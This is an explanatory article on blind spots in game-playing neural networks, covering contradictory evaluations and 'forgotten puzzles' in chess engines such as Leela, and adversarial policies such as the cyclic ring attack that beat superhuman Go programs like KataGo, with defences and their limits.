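Large contradictions are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120. In one of these, from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now play for checkmate. The rate was higher for rotated boards, probably because the positions were so unusual. The researchers also raised the rate by taking the largest difference among several versions of each board.

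They repeated the test of recommended moves with different amounts of search:

| Visits | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The first hundred visits removed most of the contradictions, and progress was slower after that. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 visits reduced contradictions by a factor of three to seven. Each doubling removed a roughly constant share of the remaining contradictions, so these errors become rarer with more search but don't disappear at any particular level.

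Someone searching for such errors will also find them more often than random sampling suggests. Fluri and colleagues wrote a program that kept the boards with the largest contradictions, swapped pieces between them and made small random changes. With 1,600 visits per position, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of randomly generated boards and in 0.08–0.2% of the boards this program produced. The program did not learn to play chess, unlike the adversaries other researchers had already trained, which played whole games against Go engines.

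Stockfish also gave inconsistent evaluations in all the tests, with both its neural network and its old handwritten evaluator. But an engine could pass every test and still be wrong. For example, if it mistakenly scores a fortress as winning, it will probably score the mirrored position as winning too.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in Go in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, adding one or two "meaningless" stones where they don't affect the outcome. In one example, two such stones made KataGo switch away from a move at the edge of the board, even with 50 visits of search.

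One attack on Go programs searched for irrelevant stones that would cause an error. It succeeded over 90% of the time against networks without search, and over 58% of the time against programs using 50 visits, which is far fewer than engines use in serious play. Because the attack looked specifically for harmful stones, these rates don't mean that most irrelevant stones confuse a Go program. They do suggest that the networks' judgement depends partly on details a human player would ignore, and that a small search only partly corrects for this.

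### Fortresses and Penrose positions

Engines also fail on positions that people composed to exploit the difference between calculation and understanding. The best known is named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. White can draw it by keeping the king on light squares, even though Black's queen, two rooks and three bishops against four white pawns look like an easy win. The queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares.

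A person can see in a few seconds that Black can't make progress, but Black is still far ahead in material in every position an engine's search reaches. As described above, AlphaZero solved very few such puzzles until it practised on them, so its network could learn to evaluate these positions.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors with a team of players. They added an input to AlphaZero's network that selects one of several players, and trained the players to have different styles. The team generates a wider range of ideas than a single player and selects the most promising. It solved more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero, including Penrose positions, and was 50 Elo stronger in games, an expected score of about 57%.

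A team of players can help because its members don't all make the same mistakes. One may correctly score a whole group of positions that another misjudges. But if every member misjudges a fortress, the team will too.

Recent networks can recognise at least some fortresses without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela reached a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish scored one position from this game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. The paper equates +3 with a winning chance above 99%. The paper's largest network, with 240 million parameters, gave a 76.3% chance of a draw without search and a probability of 92.8% to the only move that holds the draw.

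In this position, a better evaluator helped more than searching billions of additional positions. But the researchers chose this game as a striking example, and a single game can't show how often the network is right about fortresses. Stockfish has since improved, and its developers report that Stockfish 18 handles fortresses better.

### Forgotten puzzles

Some errors occur even though the network has apparently computed the right move. Modern Leela networks are transformers, the type of network language models use, and process a position in a series of layers. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that one such network represents moves up to seven plies ahead in a single pass, before any tree search.

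Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same family of networks. They passed the result of each layer through Leela's final output stage to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", along with 23,601 of similar difficulty that the network solved.

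In one example, White can give up a rook to win Black's queen. The network gave the rook move a probability of 83% after layer 10 but only 32% in its final output, while a quiet king move rose from under 1% to 53%. This example is typical of the puzzles that the network solved in an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68% of them.

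Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution in the last layers. To test this, they altered the network's internal activity to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original missed and failed on 129 that the original solved.

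This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the errors, but the change may also have helped simply because puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions, so a network that favours aggressive moves will solve more of them. The changed network solved about a third of the puzzles that the original had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover. An early preference for the right move also doesn't always come from looking ahead. When the researchers cut one connection that carries information about the later move back to the first, the right move lost its lead in 30% of the relevant puzzles. They consider this a lower limit because the information can also take other routes.

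Leela's evaluator misjudges these positions too, but usually only until someone plays the right move. The table gives its average forecast for the player to move.

| Puzzles | Win, before the solution | Draw | Loss | Win, after the solving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The position in the rook sacrifice example was winning from the start, but the forecast chance of winning was 20.0% before the first move and 99.5% after it.

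The low forecast makes sense if the evaluator is estimating v^p, the value under a policy, for a player who follows Leela's policy without search. The researchers averaged the evaluator's forecasts after every legal move, weighting each forecast by the policy's probability of playing that move. The average was a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct forecast of 21.6%. The solving move contributed more than half of the 23.0%, although the policy gave it an average probability of only 17%.

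But Leela's evaluator learned from games in which a search chose the moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, its most visited move was the solution in 99.4% of them. So 21.6% is too low even as a forecast of the kind of play that produced its training labels. They think these positions most likely never occurred in training, where preferring safe moves would usually have been right.

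Normal search repairs most of these errors quickly:

| Visits | Forgotten puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The search succeeds because it only has to try the right move once before the evaluator scores the position as good. The training search missed the solution in 49 puzzles. In most of them, the evaluator still scored the position as losing after the right move, so the search soon moved on to other moves.

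## How do weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

Most known errors in strong engines occur in positions that someone composed, generated or picked out after a game. To win by exploiting such an error, an opponent has to reach the position through legal moves against a program that searches before every reply. In 2017 the machine-learning researcher Thomas Anthony gave a reason to think this would rarely work. He had developed a training method much like AlphaGo Zero's and was trying to explain why such training is so stable.

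Anthony argued that tree search examines all the plausible moves, including ones the program would not play. To reach a position unlike those the network trained on, an opponent must choose a move that self-play avoided, and the search will usually have found a strong answer to it. By the time the board looks unfamiliar, the program should be too far ahead to lose. He also expected self-play to remove weaknesses early. If a network played some position badly, the search would look ahead to that position and find better moves before an opponent could learn to steer the game there.

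Anthony's argument was about training, but it seems to apply also to people who set out to break a finished program. Part of it held up when researchers tried to break KataGo. In a typical game, KataGo lost to a player trained only to beat it, despite estimating its winning chances at over 90% before move 10. A strong human would have agreed with that estimate.

### Training a player to beat one program

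That game comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. They froze this network, the victim, so it could not learn from its losses. They assumed an attacker could run the network on any position but not read its weights.

The adversary was a much smaller network that started from random weights. Its training, which the researchers call victim-play, differs from ordinary self-play in a few ways:

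1. The adversary plays its games against the frozen victim, not against itself.
2. Before each move it runs a tree search of 600 visits. At its own turns in the tree, the search uses the normal selection rule. At the victim's turns, it draws a reply from the victim's policy network.
3. Training uses only the positions where the adversary was about to move, so the adversary does not learn to imitate the victim.
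4. Once the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger victim. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo, works up to the strongest version, and then faces that version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The change to the search lets the adversary aim for traps. Suppose a move wins (+1) unless the victim finds one particular reply, in which case it loses (−1). An ordinary search that assumes the victim will find this reply scores the move at −1, so a player using it avoids the move. If the victim's policy gives the reply a probability of 5%, the adversary's search scores the move at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the adversary plays it. The adversary's search estimates the position's value against the victim's policy instead of the optimal value, v*.

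This model of the victim is incomplete, because the real victim usually searches before it moves. Simulating that search too would have multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits. For the finished adversary, the simpler model worked so well that exact simulation brought no gain in the tests where the researchers had enough compute to try it.

Starting against weak opponents matters because a random player would lose every game to the strongest KataGo and learn little from the results. The adversary could still learn something from its losses, because KataGo's method also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game.

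### The passing trick

The first successful adversary exploited the way computer Go games end. Under the rules the researchers used, the game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player then scores a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. Human players remove dead stones before scoring, but these rules mostly leave them on the board. A few dead white stones can therefore stop the empty points in a large black territory from counting.

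The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, scored those stones as dead and passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead. It won 99.9% of its games this way, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

In a sample of 250 games against the adversary, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it kept playing. After KataGo's last move, its evaluator always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own evaluator predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. A network can clearly learn to evaluate these positions, so Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because its self-play games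 had contained nothing like them.

KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as part of its input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. These facts count against some observers' objection that it was only behaving like a sensible human player, who would also consider the game won. But the trick hardly works against search. KataGo resisted it with only 32 visits, probably because a short search can reach the two passes that end the game, where the score is calculated exactly from the rules.

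The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside territory that the opponent can never take. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this version. A rule was enough because the attack depended on KataGo passing, and a program can calculate exactly when passing is safe. But the rule can also force KataGo to play in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones and passing is best. Another adversary learned to beat the patched program by setting up these standoffs.

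### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary learned the cyclic attack. This made-up position shows the idea, with X for the victim and O for the adversary:

```
. O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
. O O O . O O O .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The O group in the middle has two eyes, so X can't capture it. Twenty X stones form a closed ring around it, and a wall of O stones surrounds the ring. The ring has no eyes and only one liberty, the gap in the lower wall. O plays there and captures all twenty stones.

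In real games the ring is often larger, and the adversary needs most of the game to build the trap. The researchers describe a typical win against KataGo, which played Black and used 1,600 search visits per move.

The adversary opened with odd, weak moves. At move 20 it began a small square group in one quarter of the board, which a strong player would consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre. KataGo's stones in the upper left had formed a closed loop around the small group, and from move 74 the adversary surrounded them over more than a hundred moves. KataGo left many of these moves unanswered, perhaps because it was already strong in that area.

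Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found such a move. After move 189 the ring could not escape, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, and then collapses. In some games it swings wildly before collapsing. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly and is less confident.

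The adversary learned a different attack before this one. Less than halfway through its training, it was beating KataGo playing without search by surrounding large groups that had few liberties left while offering many small captures nearby. That attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary later settled on rings, but it began to beat KataGo with search consistently only near the end of its training, when it had learned to make the decisive move earlier.

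The search misses the capture because it comes several moves after the mistake. In 25 wins by an older version of the adversary against KataGo with modest search, KataGo's last chance to win came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins by the finished version against KataGo with ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
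| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo played these games without the passing rule, so the rule did not cause its losses. More search helps KataGo. The drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance, although the difference between 82% and 72% could be, with 50 games in each of the last two rows. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, while the adversary used only 600 visits.

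Searching even longer may not be enough. The researchers tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. Each was the last position from which it could have won. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five. As with fortresses, the evaluator probably makes the same error in most of the extra positions searched.

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman from about 128 visits. They put its rating with 512 visits at about 4,500, on a scale where the best human player had 3,845. The exact numbers are doubtful because they come from a chain of comparisons between programs, but 4,096 visits is so far above 128 that KataGo should still be superhuman at that setting even if the estimates are well off.

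Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with under 8%, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. This is much less computing power than building a stronger Go program would take, though it would still take a single graphics processor several years.

The games tend to end in lopsided scores because the adversary gives up most of the board, and the result depends on whether it captures the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

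### A champion that novices beat

Tony Wang, one of the researchers, is a novice at Go. He won both his games against the adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the website's *Human games* page. He beat the adversary that used the passing trick by more than 250 points. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

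KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, while its games against people put it thousands of points below.

Results that form a circle like this are called non-transitive. They show that the program that beat KataGo is not simply a better Go player, because a better player would also beat the opponents that KataGo beats. This program loses to novices, so its wins must depend on something particular to KataGo's play.

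The games against people were an imperfect test because the adversary still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. It might have done better with an accurate model of its human opponents. But its attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo, so the researchers doubt that such a model would have helped much.

Odd play is not enough to beat KataGo either. Wang and colleagues tried random moves near the edge, filling the board in a spiral, and mirroring KataGo's moves. Playing random edge moves as White won almost half the games against KataGo without search, but none of these methods worked well once KataGo searched with four visits per move.

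Greater skill may have made KataGo easier to trap. Partway through training, the adversary was getting better against strong versions of KataGo but worse against a very early one. The researchers think that the early version played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, whether or not it needed them, and some of these happened to save its large group. A stronger player doesn't play extra moves to defend groups it considers safe, so it lacks this protection when it misjudges one.

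### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer help. He played 15 games on KGS against the strongest program there, a customised KataGo, and won 14. In the other game he captured the ring but still lost on points. He even beat this program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

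*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from 2023, gives the method as a recipe:

- Build a small group inside the opponent's territory, with barely enough room to live.
- Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the surrounding stones.
- Fill the ring's liberties while the program plays elsewhere.

The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. That takes enough skill that, according to the post, most readers probably couldn't do it. Unlike the adversary, Pelrine is not a weak player by normal standards.

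The attack works on other programs too. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against the Go program Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both playing at superhuman strength. The adversary's search still used KataGo to predict its opponent's replies, so it kept predicting the wrong ones.

These rates are low and based on a handful of wins, but a beginner should score zero. In a comment on the forum post, the researchers pointed out that anyone who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked player would rank among the best 250 in the world. They also said the adversary won these games by capturing rings. *Human games* records that Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000 visits. An adversary trained against Leela Zero would probably do much better than 6.1%.

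### Why rings?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has offered the most detailed explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer, a point on the board receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours. Information about one end of a long string has to pass from stone to stone over many layers to reach the other end.

To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs something like a count of the group's liberties. Wu suggests, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that the network passes a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding any new liberties at each stone. For four stones in a row with one new liberty each, the total goes from 1 to 4, which is correct. This also works for shapes with branches. But in a closed ring, nothing marks where the count began, so it can go round again and add the same liberties on every lap.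 After three laps, a ring with four liberties would appear to have twelve and look very safe.

KataGo also gets some liberty counts from a hand-written routine, so the network doesn't have to compute every count. Wu's account therefore makes most sense as a description of how the network evaluates a group's safety several moves ahead, before the group is down to its last liberties. That reading would also fit the sudden collapse in KataGo's estimate just before the capture.

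The forum poster doubted that this was a complete explanation, because KataGo correctly solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo should solve them if his explanation is right. He had also edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer joined up but the inner group stayed surrounded, and KataGo's misjudgement consistently disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that the general idea was right, though not necessarily every detail.

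Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They compared its internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference completed or broke a ring without changing which groups could live. At layer 26, a few of the network's 256 channels (each a map of the board with one number per point) changed across the whole board. This did not happen when neither position in a pair contained a complete ring, and earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions.

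So the network responds to the ring itself, and the researchers can roughly locate where this becomes visible. The comparison doesn't show what those channels calculate, and the researchers caution that the error may start in an earlier layer. The results are consistent with Wu's double counting, but also with other ways of misreading a ring.

Millions of games of self-play didn't correct the mistake, partly because it rarely mattered. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A correct method would also use more of the network's capacity, because the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Since the simple method was right almost everywhere, training did little to favor a correct one.

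Rarity may not be the only reason KataGo misjudges rings. It had trained on about 57 million games, so even if rings appeared in only one game in ten thousand, it would have had thousands of examples. But both players in self-play use the same evaluator, so if it scores a ring as safe, neither will use dozens of moves to surround it. A ring that nobody attacks usually survives, and the result of the game then reinforces the wrong score. This is a gap in Anthony's argument, because search can only improve play in a position if it detects that something is going wrong there.

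The way KataGo's convolutional network passes information may explain why it misjudges rings in particular, and the lack of variety in self-play explains why the error survived training. More practice with rings improved KataGo's judgement, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries still beat the retrained networks by capturing rings. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that an adversary also beat a Go program built on a transformer, so convolution can't explain every weakness of this kind.

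### AlphaZero and chess

Timbers and colleagues separately attacked a copy of AlphaZero at Go with a very similar method. Their adversary also used the opponent's policy in its search and trained against an opponent that was given increasing amounts of search. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

That victim's strength is less clear because it had never played people or any version of KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated it through three other opponents with known results. The estimates ranged from the level of a top-300 professional to slightly better than the best humans. The result is therefore weaker evidence about superhuman play than the KataGo games are, but it shows that a trained adversary can beat a program without KataGo's particular design.

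All these attacks were on Go programs, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. There is much less evidence that such attacks would work in chess. The fortresses that AlphaZero misjudged and the contradictory scores that Fluri and colleagues found in Leela show that chess evaluators have blind spots too. But those tests started from chosen positions, which an adversary would have to reach from the start of a game.

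A weak player may also gain less from exploiting a chess engine's blind spots. In Go, a player can concede most of the board and win it back with one capture. A chess player who falls far behind in material has fewer ways to recover, and the best-known blind spot, the fortress, only saves a draw. Leela drew a lost game against Stockfish with a fortress, but a novice would have to survive long enough to build one.

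### Are these programs still superhuman?

The forum post's title says that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, since a strong amateur can beat the best of them almost at will. Some readers objected that the credit belongs to the computer that found the attack, using up to 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The post's author compared this to chess, where a player who uses an engine to find a flaw in an opponent's games and then exploits it has still won the match. Pelrine also had to understand an idea and apply it in new positions, because he had no list of moves to memorise.

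The comparison with preparation is fair, but the trained adversary plays at a novice's level, and a novice could hardly beat a human champion by exploiting a flaw in the champion's openings. Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American that his team now uses the more careful phrase "typically superhuman". Wu likewise calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

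Wu's distinction matches what an Elo rating measures, which is a program's results against the opponents it has met. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they trained a program to look for one.

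## Can the Go weakness be trained or searched away?

Training and search have so far only partly removed the weakness. After training on examples of the cyclic attack, KataGo almost stopped losing to the adversary that had found it. But new adversaries trained against defended programs won many of their games, usually with another version of the same attack. Longer search defeats some of the new attacks and only weakens others.

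Most of the evidence comes from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, in which several of the researchers who found the original attack tested three defences. They trained each new adversary as before, against a frozen copy of the defended program, and gave it 600 visits per move.

### Three ways to measure robustness

Nobody can test a program against every possible opponent, so the researchers propose three more practical standards.

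Human robustness means that a program doesn't make losing mistakes that a person would avoid. In the test, an imagined observer who knows how a game will turn out can pause it and let a person of ordinary skill choose some of the program's moves. The program fails if that person, without knowing what comes next, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's habit of capturing stones that are already dead. All the defended programs failed. In a cyclic attack, for example, an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring while there was still time.

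Training-compute robustness is the least computing power an attacker needs to train an adversary that beats the program at a given rate while using no more computing power per move than the program does. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because an attack that needs less training may exist. Winning half the games can't require more computing power than training the program did, since an attacker could train an equal program the same way. An attacker who can copy the program's weights can win half the games without any training.

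Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results improve when it searches longer. For comparison, each program played a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. Each defended program needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat that copy.

### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online then found other versions of the attack. Wu added positions from these too, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

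This method had worked on another weakness. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence, until the developers added positions from it to the training games.

The training also worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo was winning 94.1% of 2,000 games against it without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wu was cautious, describing KataGo that year as "partially resistant" to the attack. But after the researchers retrained the adversary against the May network, the adversary won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

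The December 2023 network had received more than three times as much of this training as the May network. Another retrained adversary still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 visits, far fewer than in either test. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, unlike the original adversary. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that still worked.

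In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attack to the network's training. By May, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which learned to build larger, oblong rings. It beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

This last adversary started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed 293 more GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is one V100 GPU running for a day). That is less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 GPU-days used to train the KataGo network it beat. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training to save money on longer searches.

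### The gift attack

The researchers also looked for attacks that didn't use rings by training one adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build them. It found a new attack and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Training it took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had been dead, which reverses the result of the game.

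The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Giving away the stones would not have helped even without the rule. A person would connect the threatened stones. Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudged these positions too, so the weakness probably existed before anyone trained an adversary to exploit it.

Longer search works much better against this attack than against cyclic attacks. KataGo loses the benefit of its gift within a few moves, so a search that looks closely at that part of the board will find the problem. The adversary has to arrange the whole board so that KataGo searches there enough to choose the bad move but not enough to reject it, which becomes very difficult above about 1,000 visits. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before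 the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had learned the original cyclic attack, could carry out the gift attack when KataGo played without search, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training, the adversary played more than 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits and lost them all.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

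If each defence only stops the attacks it has trained on, a natural response is to repeat the process until the attacker runs out of ideas. The researchers tried this with the 2022 KataGo network, which had received no training on rings:

1. They trained KataGo on a mixture of games, with 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The self-play games helped to preserve its general strength.
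2. They froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most games at a chosen search level or used up its computing budget.
3. They repeated both steps, for nine rounds in total.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, probably because their games stayed in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play badly by ordinary standards.

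A final adversary, trained against the finished program, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much computing power as training the defended program.

All the adversaries in the series used rings, but they varied the ring's position, the stones inside it and its size, which ranged from surrounding a very small group to surrounding a large one. A person would see these as small variations on the same attack, and the same defence works against all of them, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately.

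A real attacker might not have access to earlier versions of a program, so the researchers also trained two adversaries against only the finished version. The first learned to exploit the bamboo joint, a normally strong connection in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner plays on the other and the stones stay connected.

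The adversary lets KataGo build a ring that contains several of these joints. In a game shown in *Iterated adversarial training*, the first joint appears at move 24, and a large ring has formed by move 102. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, which leaves the ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the many stones that the adversary had left exposed.

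This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other, which began by passing several times, won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. The defence therefore seems to work much better against new attacks when KataGo searches longer, although the final adversary of the nine-round series still won often at 4,096 visits.

### Changing the network

To test Wu's idea that KataGo misjudges rings because its network is convolutional, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead. It divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and each patch can receive information from all the others in every layer.

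The program learned entirely from its own games and, with 32,768 visits per move, played at about the level of the best human players. A version with more search won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, because its training had not included the special positions KataGo had needed.

The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with a cyclic attack, which he found easier than his attacks on KataGo.

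One test position shows how specific the error is. On an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with 512 visits. When one stone was changed to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position roughly correctly, but on a full-sized board the adversary could create problems that needed far more search.

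The weakness can therefore have causes other than convolution, but one experiment doesn't show that every transformer would be as vulnerable. The program had received about a sixtieth as much training as the December 2023 KataGo. Retraining the adversary took 409 GPU-days, while training the program took 563. The researchers accept that a much deeper transformer might do better.

A mixed design has had more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. The team compared it with a purely convolutional network on 24 games from the original cyclic adversary:

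| Measure | Convolutional | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the attack | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Mean squared error of the evaluator on ring positions | 2.58 | 1.07 |

The improvement is large, but the error is still high. On the usual scale from −1 to +1, an evaluator that always output 0 would have an error of 1. ResTNet was therefore about as accurate as that, while the convolutional network was confidently wrong about many rings. The test also used a fixed set of games. A new adversary trained against ResTNet might do much better, as new adversaries did against the other defended programs.

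Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. The convolutional one still misjudged rings badly, so self-play can't be the only cause. Human games probably contain too few contested rings for a network to learn to judge them.

### Why new versions keep working

Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195. A defender has to find an attack before training against it, so anyone who wants to stop attacks in advance needs the compute for both, even though these figures seem to favour the defender.

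The attacker also has the advantage of being able to study the finished program. It needs only one version of the attack that works, so the defender has to protect against every version.

The defender could overcome this if training on a few rings taught the network a general rule about rings. This apparently happens only to a limited extent, if at all. The final adversary from the nine-round experiment had never trained against the December 2023 KataGo, which had learned from a different collection of ring positions. It still won 36% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, so the two defended programs evidently had some of the same weaknesses.

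The nine rounds also show why a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, but the final adversary beat all of those programs, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck on strategies that worked only occasionally.

Progress in this kind of training is also hard to predict, as the original adversary's late success against long searches showed. With more training, the adversaries trained only against the finished program might have improved just as suddenly or stayed at 4% and 5%.

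### What the defences and longer searches achieve

The table gives the new adversaries' win rates against programs that had trained on cyclic attacks. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary with that used to train the program it played. The adversary's figure includes the training of any earlier adversaries it started from.

| Defended program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute |
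|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Early passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The original adversary won 97% of its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, and no new adversary has matched that against a defended KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also reports that new attacks required more computing power to find. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, while the final one in the nine-round series took 7,337 in total.

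But attacks didn't always take more compute to train. The bamboo-joint adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to beat the undefended program. The defense helped mainly when KataGo searched longer.

More search defends KataGo much better against some attacks than others. Increasing it from 512 to 4,096 visits almost eliminated the bamboo-joint attack, but increasing it from 4,096 to 65,536 visits reduced the larger-ring adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%. A user who tested KataGo only against the bamboo-joint attack would wrongly conclude that a few thousand visits were enough to protect it.

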